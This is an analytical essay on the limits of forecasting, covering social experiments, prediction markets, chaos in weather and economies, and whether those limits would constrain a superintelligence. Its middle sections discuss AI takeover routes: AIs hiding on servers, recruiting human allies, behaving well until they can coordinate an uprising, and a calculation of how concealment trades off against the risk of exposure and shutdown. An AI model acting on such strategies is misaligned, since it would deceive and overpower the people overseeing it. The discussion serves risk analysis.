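Researchers can measure irreducible error directly by repeating the same situation and seeing how much the results vary. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Watts did this in the Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. They invited 14,341 people to a website to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see other people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

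All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in each. The best songs, as measured by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could have almost any result. When the researchers made the counts more influential by listing songs in order of popularity, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

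Someone with a better ear for music could not have predicted these differences, because the songs were identical in every world. The differences came from who arrived early and what they happened to choose. This is strong evidence of irreducible error in forecasts made before a song's release. It applies much less to forecasts made after seeing the first few hundred downloads.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied the same problem using 852 million tweets containing links, posted by 51 million Twitter users. They tried to predict how many retweets each tweet would receive, using only information available before the first retweet. What the link was about explained less than 5% of the variation in retweets (an R² below 0.05). Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding how many retweets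 the user usually received raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Further information barely improved the predictions.

The best score in earlier work of this kind was about 0.34, so better data and methods had helped. To estimate how much more predictions could improve, Martin and colleagues built a simulated network of seven million users in which links spread from person to person with a fixed probability. They ran the simulation 1,000 times from each starting situation. The simulation involves chance at every step but no chaos.

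In a simple simulation of Twitter, a forecaster who knew the starting situation perfectly scored about 0.93 when every link was equally contagious. When contagiousness varied between links by about 15% of its average, the score fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew the exact value for every link. Errors in that knowledge lowered the score further. Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is not very different from the 0.48 they achieved. Their conclusion depends on how well the simulation represents Twitter. Even a limit of 0.60 would allow a forecaster to explain a quarter more of the variation than their best model did.

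### Football, films and the room above

The studies of families and tweets tested statistical models, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about skilled people. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to testing that claim, because it compares prediction markets with extremely simple models. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices combine their knowledge.

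For American football, their model needs only the two teams' records over their last 16 games:

chance that the home team wins = 0.58 + (home team's share of wins − visitors' share of wins) / 2

The 0.58 is the share of games that home teams win. If the home team has won 75% of its recent games and the visitors 50%, the model gives the home team a chance of about 70%. The researchers converted these chances into predicted points differences to compare the model with the Las Vegas betting market. The market's typical error was 13.3 points, and the model's was only 0.4 points (3%) larger. In nearly 20,000 baseball games, a similar model matched the market to two decimal places.

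The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a market that uses play money, and a statistical model each predicted the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films. The model used only the number of screens a film would open on and the number of people who had searched for it online that week. Its error was 6% larger than the market's.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, still thinks most forecasting is close to its limit. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a 2026 post in his newsletter AGI Friday, he compares most of the predictions people care about to predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters in the next couple of years, though he concedes that a true superintelligence might be different.

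The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that sport is a poor guide because its organisers design it to be uncertain. Nobody would watch a league with an obvious winner, so leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. He also argues that 3% is less trivial than it sounds. Knowing the two teams' records reduced the error by 0.8 points, compared with knowing only which team was at home, and the market reduced it by a further 0.4 points, half as much.

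Goel and colleagues anticipated the objection about sport and repeated the football test using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record. The markets still beat the simple model by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. This partly answers the objection, but even these teams play under rules that keep them similar. The film result avoids the problem, since studios do not try to make revenue unpredictable. But cinemas give more screens to films they expect to be popular, so the "simple" model already includes a forecast by people in the industry.

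Geopolitics seems to be more predictable than football. Alexander calculates that football markets improved on a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04 in Brier score, while professional forecasters on Metaculus improved on it by 0.13. Part of the difference comes from easy questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The comparison also measures only the uncertainty that people have already removed. If guessing 50% scores 0.25, the professionals score about 0.12, and a better forecaster might be able to remove most of that remaining error or very little of it.

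Alexander tries to estimate how much room for improvement remains by assuming that the best possible AI would beat people by as much as markets beat simple models, an elite forecasting team beats ordinary professionals, or chess engines beat grandmasters. If a market of skilled forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that then happens, he estimates that such an AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the comparison. The arithmetic is rough, but the figures give an idea of what "meaningfully outperform" might mean in practice. Goel and colleagues doubt that a few percentage points matter for most political or business decisions, though they accept that such gains can add up in betting and high-frequency trading. Alexander would be pleased with even four points, and he puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%.

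In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, accepts that forecasting has some irreducible error but sees no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Someone looking for the limit in 1980 would probably have chosen professional pundits. By 2010 the best candidates were individual superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. Each of these limits would have been too low. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that the current best is the best possible, but improvements can also get smaller as they approach a real limit. The group itself thinks Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may not be much room left for improvement.

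Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI won't become vastly better than people at forecasting, but he thinks it eventually will at most other things. They treat chess as the exception and forecasting as typical of the tasks that matter. He compares their forecasting test to pointing out that AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

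## The case that acting well needs little long-range prediction

If Reeves is right that AI will stay close to the best human forecasters but overtake the best people at most other tasks, then those tasks cannot depend much on forecasting. Several critics of the argument from chaos also hold that acting well depends little on forecasting. They distinguish prediction from steering, which means acting to make a preferred outcome more likely. They add that an agent in a contest only has to do better than its rivals, which may take much less than predicting events years ahead.

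### Steering without a forecast

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's work pointed out that people deal with weather partly by forecasting it and partly by preparing for whatever comes. A roof keeps the rain out even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given day next year. Similarly, a government cannot predict a storm's path months ahead, but it can reduce hurricane damage by ending subsidies for insuring houses on exposed coasts. That policy takes decades to have its full effect, but it requires knowing only that hurricanes hit some coasts more often than others.

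An agent can also choose a plan that lets it wait for information. Take a firm that must decide on a factory before it knows the demand, and suppose that high and low demand are equally likely and that nobody can predict which will come. The figures here are invented:

| Plan | High demand | Low demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a large factory now | gain $10m | lose $8m | gain $1m |
| Build a small one, expand if demand is high | gain $7m | lose $1m | gain $3m |
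| Foresee demand, and build the large one only if it will be high | gain $10m | $0 | gain $5m |

A perfect forecast is worth $4 million per decision to a firm that would otherwise commit to the large factory, but only $2 million to a firm that can start small. Being able to start small therefore provides half the benefit of a perfect forecast without any prediction. If the firm can't start small, or if a competitor would take the whole market in the meantime, the forecast is worth the full $4 million.

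An agent also doesn't need to understand the options it rejects. If one course of action leads to a situation that nobody could predict and another reliably leads to a good result, the agent can take the second without studying the first. Another reader of Heninger and Johnson applied this to a superintelligent adviser, arguing that a sensible user would ask it for a plan that solves a problem, and a competent adviser would produce one that didn't require predicting anything unpredictable. This works only if such a plan exists, and there may be none for someone who wants to hold elected office, because they have to go through an election whose result may be unpredictable.

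Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a result can be predictable even when the path to it is not. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give the example of a person playing the chess engine Stockfish, who cannot predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. They expect the same of AI systems that steer the real world. The example helps to separate predicting moves from predicting results, but people are confident about Stockfish because it has a long record of winning under fixed rules, and no AI has a comparable record of steering societies.

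These examples show that an actor can succeed despite poor foresight, but not that more intelligence helps. Anyone can put up a roof, and if starting with a small factory is the obvious plan, a brilliant firm and an ordinary one will both choose it and earn the same. Superior intelligence helps only if it lets an actor find flexible plans that others miss, create new options, or carry out the same plan better.

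One way to carry out a plan better is to do it faster. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can predict a player who chooses at random, so even a superintelligence would win only a third of the rounds if it had to choose at the same moment. The Ishikawa laboratory in Japan built a robot hand that uses a high-speed camera to detect which shape the opponent's hand is forming and responds before a person can notice the delay, so it doesn't need a theory of the opponent's mind.

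Critics of Heninger's pinball argument generalise from such machines to argue that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can partly substitute for one another. An agent that corrects small errors quickly can manage with crude forecasts and weak interventions, while a slow one needs either a better forecast or a stronger intervention. Their main example is the fusion reactor, where the plasma would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fairly simple controllers hold it in place because they react quickly enough.

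Gwern quotes a saying attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people will predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. The saying is the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture on weather from about 1950. The later history of weather is a reason not to take it too literally, since forecasts have improved enormously but nobody can steer a hurricane. A system that is sensitive to small pushes is easy to control only if the agent knows where to push and can push again when the result drifts.

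People, unlike plasma, may also resist when they notice that someone is steering them. A rival that observes and corrects more often can cancel the effects of a cleverer agent's interventions, and no agent can outguess a rival on decisions the rival makes at random. Speed therefore helps most where the other side is slow and the agent learns the results of its actions quickly.

### If chaos ruled out planning, people could not plan either

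People carry out long plans. President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in 1961, and astronauts landed in 1969. The programme survived Kennedy's assassination in 1963, which nobody had foreseen. In its simplest form, the argument from chaos would rule out such plans by people as well as by a superintelligence.

Anyone who defends diminishing returns by claiming that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities would have to explain why these run out at about the present level of human ability, rather than that of 1700 or 2200. Most sceptics about superintelligence expect human knowledge and institutions to keep improving, so they already accept that some useful regularities remain to be found.

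The objection refutes the claim that chaos makes planning futile, but not the more modest claim of diminishing returns. People could succeed at many plans even if each further gain in intelligence helped less. The moon landing is also an example that favors the objection, because most of the difficulty lay in engineering, and the engineers could test each part before relying on it. Planned attempts to reshape whole societies have a much worse record.

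Intelligence can have large consequences even if its returns diminish sharply, as Gwern illustrates by comparing animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem eleven times as clever, so each extra neuron probably contributed less than the one before. Yet humans came to control much of the planet and drove many other species to extinction. Neuron counts cannot be the whole explanation, since elephants have three times as many as people, and Barak and Edelman would give most of the credit to language and accumulated knowledge. But whatever the cause, diminishing returns did not keep the difference in power small.

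*Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essay in which Gwern makes this comparison, is a reply to an argument similar to the one from chaos. For some problems, the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If every added item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle only about ten more items. The prediction horizon follows the same logarithmic pattern. The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against explosive growth in machine intelligence. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, Naam calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could do better by copying itself.

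Gwern breaks the complexity argument into several premises. The first two are that most important problems are exponentially hard, and that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. The others are that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and that slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run. The conclusion depends on every premise, and Gwern disputes them all.

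The first link fails when an approximate answer is good enough. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a famously hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can navigate well if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

Only the second of these replies, changing the problem, carries over fully to chaos. A company that cannot predict what its customers will want next year can sign them to contracts this year. Approximation carries over less well, because a nearly optimal route is almost as good as the best one, while a forecast from nearly perfect measurements of a chaotic system eventually becomes worthless.

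### A small edge over rivals

The last links in Gwern's chain, from a slightly better agent to slightly better results, matter most in a contest. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, reached a peak rating of 2882, and the engine Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. Gwern calculates from the rating formula that Komodo would take about 94% of the points against Carlsen at his peak. If every game ended in a win or a loss, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Upsets are rarer in a match than in a single game because Carlsen would have to win three games.

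Small advantages also multiply when success depends on several things going well. If a project passes through ten stages and an agent is 10% more productive at each, its final output is about 2.6 times as large (1.1¹⁰). Gwern suggests that this helps explain why modest differences in human ability go with large differences in scientific output. Small gains matter more when profit margins are thin. A shipping company may keep only a few per cent of its revenue as profit, so removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes would give it a major advantage over its competitors.

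A classic problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, gives a precise version of the idea. Two players start with the same number of units, N, and bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. The favoured player wins each bet with probability 0.51. For every sequence of bets that ends in victory for the favoured player, there is a mirror-image sequence, with wins and losses swapped, that ends in defeat. The victorious sequence contains exactly N more wins than losses, so it is (0.51/0.49)ᴺ times as likely as its mirror image. Those are the odds that the favoured player takes everything, and they convert to a probability of

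1 / (1 + (0.49/0.51)ᴺ)

| Units each player starts with | Chance that the favoured player takes everything | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1 |
| 5 | 55% | 25 |
| 20 | 69% | 380 |
| 50 | 88% | 1,900 |
| 100 | 98% | 4,800 |

The favoured player never sees further ahead than a single bet, and predicts even that one barely better than a coin toss.

The favoured player can start much poorer than the rival and still usually win. With 100 units against 10,000, the favoured player wins everything about 98% of the time, although this now takes about 490,000 bets on average. The main danger is a run of bad luck near the beginning, and 100 units are usually enough to survive it. With only 10 units against 1,000, the chance of winning everything falls to 33%.

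These results hold only if the bets are small, independent and numerous, the edge persists and the rival keeps playing. Social contests often don't meet these conditions. A hundred investments that would all fail if parliament passed one law amount to a single bet. A rival who keeps losing can copy the winner's methods, leave the game or form an alliance with other losers. The weaker player can also try to raise the stakes. In the game with 100 units each, this player has a 2% chance of winning if they bet one unit at a time, but 49% if they bet everything at once. So a government that suspected an AI of gradually gaining on it would do better to force an early confrontation than to let the small contests continue.

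The pace of the bets also matters. At one bet per second, 4,800 bets take 80 minutes, but at one per week they take 92 years. A slight edge can become decisive quickly in automated trading or in probing computers for security flaws, but it would hardly have time to show in national elections, which most countries hold every few years.

### Which accounts of takeover need foresight

Some stories of AI takeover depend on long-range social prediction. AI Impacts criticises one in which a single remark sets off a long chain of human reactions that ends in catastrophe, and chaos is a very good reason to disbelieve that story. Other stories rely on different advantages.

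In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity through numbers and resources, even if they were no more intelligent than people. He assumes that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job will cost far more to train than to run. Using published estimates of those costs, he calculates that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earned money to rent more computers. He compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

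Karnofsky's AIs would need somewhere to operate that people could not easily switch off. He suggests that they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or hide their activities on a company's own machines. They would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, as people in an oppressed population avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they see a chance to rise together. The AIs would not need to forecast when their chance would come, but when it seemed to have come, they would need to judge correctly that an uprising would succeed. Karnofsky also assumes that they would all want to rise and would coordinate, and he leaves the reasons for another essay.

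Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on technology. The online resources for "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of their book, cover the technologies an advanced AI might realistically develop and why people would struggle to contain it or keep up. An AI that designed a new weapon would have to predict how the weapon would work, which is mostly a problem in physics or biology, and how people would react in the short time before they could defend themselves. A shorter contest leaves less time for social events to become unpredictable. But the AI might first need years of experiments, factories and human cooperation. A Lawfare review of the book treats it as an open question whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

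Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, written for AI Impacts in 2020, describes three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and little knowledge of the Aztec empire, and took its capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire with 168 soldiers. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannon. Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors' technology and their diplomatic and strategic skill were better than their opponents', but not by much.

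*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, his short talk from the same year, describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next one. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and at least 80,000 local allies. The process resembles the gambler's ruin, except that each victory also improves the odds in later fights. Cortés had to judge at each step whom he could beat and who might join him, but he did not need to know in 1519 what the alliance of 1521 would look like.

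The conquistadors are an imperfect example for the case against foresight. Afonso helped plan in advance how to control Indian Ocean trade, and Kokotajlo himself lists ambitious long-term planning among the reasons for their success. Cortés also destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat, which is the opposite of keeping options open. All three men had distant goals but improvised many of the steps toward them.

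Critics question how much the conquests show about skill. One reader argued that disease was the main cause of European success in the Americas, and noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs or Incas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might apply only in times of disruption, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's victories. The role of luck is harder to dismiss, because Cortés came close to destruction several times, and Kokotajlo guesses that six to twelve other expeditions wandered through the Americas, found little and died. Many of the local allies also had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, so the Spaniards did not have to create the conflict they exploited.

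An AI might not need to seize power if people handed it over. The AI Futures Project expects AI to become influential mainly because AI companies, governments and armed forces adopt it. In 2025, for example, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Karnofsky similarly expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. An AI in this position only has to predict what will satisfy its users from one month to the next, because competition between users pushes them to keep giving it more power.

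| Route to power | Main advantage | Social prediction it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of events set off by one remark | Foresight | Every link, over months or years |
| Outnumbering people | Numbers and coordination | Whether an uprising would succeed now |
| New weapons | Science and engineering | How people would react before they could respond |
| A growing alliance | Diplomacy and strategy | Who would join or resist next |
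| Gradual adoption | Usefulness | What would keep users' trust |

Chaos is a serious obstacle only to the first of these routes. The others could fail for many reasons, but a short prediction horizon is not the main one.

### When rivals have AI and mistakes are final

Barak and Edelman would mainly reply that people will have AI too. In the gambler's ruin, this brings the odds of each bet closer to even. If both players start with 100 units and the favoured player wins 50.1% of bets instead of 51%, that player's chance of taking everything falls from 98% to 60%. To get back to 98%, both players would need to start with 1,000 units, and the game would take about a hundred times as many bets. A small edge is enough only if it lasts through a very long series of contests, and rivals with similar systems have a good chance of eliminating it first.

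Karnofsky considers a version of this reply, that a balance of power between many companies and governments would stop anyone from bringing down civilisation. He thinks this would work against a single ambitious country or company, but not if AI systems on all sides shared an interest in displacing people and coordinated with each other, because the balance would then be between all AIs and all people. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well enough to win even while they compete, as the conquistadors did while fighting one another. Neither shows that AI systems built by rival organisations would combine. If they did not, each would face the other AIs as well as people.

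The other reply is that the decisive moves in a takeover may be few and irreversible. An AI that openly tried to seize power and failed would probably not get a second attempt, so a 51 to 49 edge would leave it with a 49% chance of being shut down. The attempt would be sensible only if the AI had a large advantage or could accurately predict how it would go. Foresight then matters again, but over days or weeks rather than decades.

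An AI could try to avoid the single gamble by making many small gains that nobody noticed. But each one risks discovery, and over a long series the total risk becomes large. Suppose that in the game with 100 units each, every bet also has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the favoured player, who then loses everything. That player's chance of winning falls from 98% to about 5%. With a one in 10,000 chance of exposure, it falls to about 63%. A small edge therefore helps little if an agent has to stay hidden, unless the agent is extremely good at hiding or exposure has mild consequences. Karnofsky thinks the consequences could be mild, because he expects that scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble won't persuade the world to stop using them.

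## Is society unpredictable in the way weather is?

Barak and Edelman use weather forecasting as their example of a task in which skill stops helping beyond a certain time horizon. Scientists agree that weather is chaotic, and forecasters have checked their predictions against the outcome every day for decades, so there is a record of how much advances in computers, instruments and theory have improved forecasts. Nobody has a comparable record for politics or war. The weather record is a guide to them only if societies amplify small errors as the atmosphere does.

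### One more day per decade

Weather forecasts gained about one day of useful range every ten years for more than three decades, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Forecasters' computing power meanwhile grew about tenfold every five years, so each extra day came with about a hundredfold increase in computing.

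That is a poor return even by the standard of the horizon formula. If errors about large storms double every three days, making the starting error 21% smaller lets a forecaster see one day further ahead. A hundredfold increase in computing, together with all the other improvements in those ten years, had roughly that effect. One reason the gain was so small is that weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times the computation.

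*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measures how much weather forecasts improved as computing power grew. The average error of the US weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree. The agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017.

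Differences in computing power account for 73 to 94% of the variation in weather forecast accuracy, depending on how far ahead the forecast is made. But satellites and atmospheric theory improved over the same years, so a comparison over time attributes some of their effect to computing. Thompson and colleagues reply that agencies test whether extra computing improves a forecast before they pay for it. Bauer and colleagues think the contributions are hard to separate, because a better model also lets forecasters use more observations.

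A six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 went badly wrong, and researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast with that region kept close to its observed state, about half the error over Europe disappeared. Knowing where to measure can therefore improve a forecast more than measuring everything slightly better.

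### A limit that better measurement cannot move

The horizon formula puts no limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, but Lorenz's 1969 proposal does. In the physicist Tim Palmer's account of it in Physics Today, errors about large storms double about every three days, errors about single clouds double faster, and errors about the eddies inside clouds faster still. Errors at small scales then spread to larger ones.

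Suppose that a model with perfect observations can forecast storms seven days ahead, and that its only flaw is that it ignores anything smaller than its grid. Halving the grid removes some of that flaw, but the remaining errors start at a smaller scale, where they grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds 3.5 days, and the next halving adds 1.75. Even with infinitely many halvings, the range is only

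7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

The factor of one half is only an illustration. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, derives the factor from the way a fluid's energy is spread across eddies of different sizes. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a fixed distance, so that a large k means small eddies, and suppose that the energy at each k is proportional to k⁻ᵖ. Each halving of eddy size then multiplies the time an error takes to reach the next size up by

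r = 2^((p − 3)/2)

If p is less than 3, r is less than 1, and the times add up to a finite total of 1/(1 − r) times the time at the largest scale. For ordinary turbulence, p is 5/3, so r is about 0.63 and the total is about 2.7 times the time at the largest scale. If p is exactly 3, every halving adds the same amount of time, so the total has no limit.

The limit therefore depends on facts about the atmosphere that scientists still dispute. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for p = 5/3 at the scale of large weather systems, where the measured value is closer to 3. As of 2024, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion imply a finite limit. Durran and Gingrich (2014) simulated two winter storms and found that errors in the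 large-scale pattern dominated, so the smallest eddies may often not be what spoils a forecast.

### What machine learning changed

Neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, and once trained they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Earlier researchers, including Lorenz, had doubted that anyone could forecast weather skilfully from past data alone, and one estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years.

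Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that because the training data leave out small, fast motions, the networks learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems but not their rapid error growth. The researchers tested this on a standard toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data, and errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly.

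They found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, a leading AI weather model. The version that advances the weather 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version does so for only 2.0 days. (By convention, a forecast is useful while its predicted departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones.) But the hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can add an error, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the trade-off than the toy atmosphere result.

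The AI models are chaotic, but they lack the behaviour that Lorenz described in 1969, in which smaller errors grow faster. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) looked for it in four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once. Errors spread to larger scales in all four, as expected, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence that this growth is missing comes mainly from one model, because the small-scale errors in the other three started at their maximum size. All the forecasts also began on the same day in June 2021.

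These models weaken the inference that each extra day of forecasting must take a hundred times more computing power. That figure came from one method, and researchers have since found another that needs far less computation for each forecast. The returns to intelligence include the gains from finding such methods. But the new models, though more accurate, haven't pushed the horizon far beyond ten days.

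Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit on useful weather forecasts could lie much further out. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state given to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that followed. This cut the average ten-day error by 86%. When they fitted the starting state to 32 days of later weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

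A real forecaster could not make these adjustments to the starting state, because they require knowing the next month's weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own errors, not just errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They conclude that large-scale weather may be predictable for over a month, but they have no way to find the right starting state in advance.

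### Looking for chaos in economies, plankton and games

To test a series of economic figures for chaos, a researcher finds periods when the figures moved in almost the same way and measures how quickly they diverged afterwards. The test needs many such periods, but the United States has published about 320 quarterly figures for its output since 1947, whereas a weather centre takes in around ten million observations a day. Random shocks also make similar periods diverge, and in a short series this can look like chaos.

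In 1988, the economists William Barnett and Ping Chen reported signs of chaos in measures of the American money supply. Two years later, James Ramsey, Chera Sayers and Philip Rothman argued that the method was unreliable with so little data. Stock returns are not purely random, but in *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (1991), David Hsieh attributed their pattern to the tendency of large price changes to follow large ones, and small changes to follow small ones, rather than to chaos. An investor can therefore roughly predict the size of next week's price changes, but hardly their direction.

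Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton (2003), in *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?*, estimated the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic system, for the output of several countries. In many cases they rejected the hypothesis that it was positive, though they warned that short series and noise might have affected the result. Their test also covers only a country's total output, and chaos in its politics or in a single industry might not show up in that figure.

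Ecology gives a reason not to treat these negative results as final, since chaos now appears to be more common in wild populations than ecologists long thought. In *Chaos Is Not Rare in Natural Ecosystems*, Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch (2022) tested several detection methods on simulated populations and applied the best of them to 172 real ones. They found evidence of chaos in more than 30%, while older models that described a population by a single number detected it in fewer than 10%. Chaos was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals.

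AI Impacts notes that chaos in a food web is hard to distinguish from the effects of chaotic weather. Elisa Benincà and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2008 by keeping plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory under constant conditions for more than six years. The populations still rose and fell irregularly, and nobody could have forecast them more than 15 to 30 days ahead. Populations of living things can therefore be chaotic in the strict sense, but this result may not carry over to human societies, because people, unlike plankton, make plans, sign contracts and read forecasts.

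Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013), in *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games*, came closer to human behaviour with a computer model. Two players repeatedly choose among dozens of moves with randomly generated payoffs, and each gradually favours moves that have done well. The simulations produced three kinds of behaviour:

- When the players forgot the past quickly, they settled into a single stable pattern.
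- When they had long memories and compatible interests, they settled into one of a huge number of stable patterns.
- When they had long memories and opposed interests, their choices often never settled and were chaotic.

In the second case, the outcome is hard to predict at first and easy later, much as songs in the Music Lab experiment became hits because of a few early downloads. The third case suggests that chaos is most likely in prolonged rivalries with many options, such as financial trading or war. But the model's players learn only by habit and cannot negotiate or look ahead. The model therefore shows that strategic competition can produce chaos, but not how often it does.

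### Forecasting the climate of a society

If better tests did find chaos in society, that would limit forecasts of particular events, but averages could still be predictable. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) makes a similar distinction between weather and climate. How far ahead daily weather can be forecast depends on how quickly small errors grow, whereas forecasting whether next winter will be colder than normal depends on how slowly large errors reach their maximum, which a different process may control. A Lyapunov exponent for society would measure how quickly small errors grow, so it would likewise be of little use in judging how well anyone could predict society's averages.

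Slow parts of a system make some averages predictable. Sea-surface temperature changes slowly and affects the weather, so it can help forecasters predict the coming season. Forecasters have made faster progress with slow patterns than with daily weather. ECMWF reports that in 2013 it could forecast a slow-moving band of tropical storms about 27 days ahead, a gain of roughly one day per year since 2004.

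A population's age structure changes slowly. Everyone who will be 40 in twenty years is already 20, so a government can estimate how many pensioners it will have decades ahead. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. Birth rates are harder to predict, and American demographers failed to foresee the baby boom after the Second World War.

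Some technological trends are also fairly steady. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and François Lafond (2016) modelled the cost of each of 53 technologies as a steady trend with random shocks. In the simplest version of such a model, the typical error grows with the square root of time, so a forecast four times as long is only twice as far off. Uncertainty about the trend itself makes long forecasts worse than that. Measuring today's cost more precisely would hardly help, because most of the error comes from future shocks, which a superior forecaster would have to foresee.

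Single events can depend on differences too small to matter to any average. The 2000 American presidential election came down to Florida, which George W. Bush won by 537 votes. *The Butterfly Did It* (Wand et al., 2001) estimates that a confusing ballot paper in one county led more than 2,000 supporters of Al Gore to vote for Pat Buchanan by mistake. That is about 0.03% of the state's vote, but it was enough to change the winner. The mistake had such a large effect because an election has a single winner however small the margin, not because the error grew exponentially, as it would in a chaotic system.

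Averaging does not always remove such sensitivity. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot whatever happens, a second will join if one person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person waits for two rioters, only the first person riots. The two crowds are almost identical on average, and an opinion poll would not distinguish them. Averages are therefore much more reliable for predicting deaths, pensions or traffic, where people mostly act separately, than for predicting revolutions or bank runs.

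Lorenz also separates two kinds of climate prediction. One is predicting what will happen at a particular time, such as whether the next century will be colder than this one. The other is predicting how the climate would differ under some condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. For a society, the second kind would be a forecast of what a tax or a new voting system would do, whenever someone introduced it. A planner often needs this kind more than the first.

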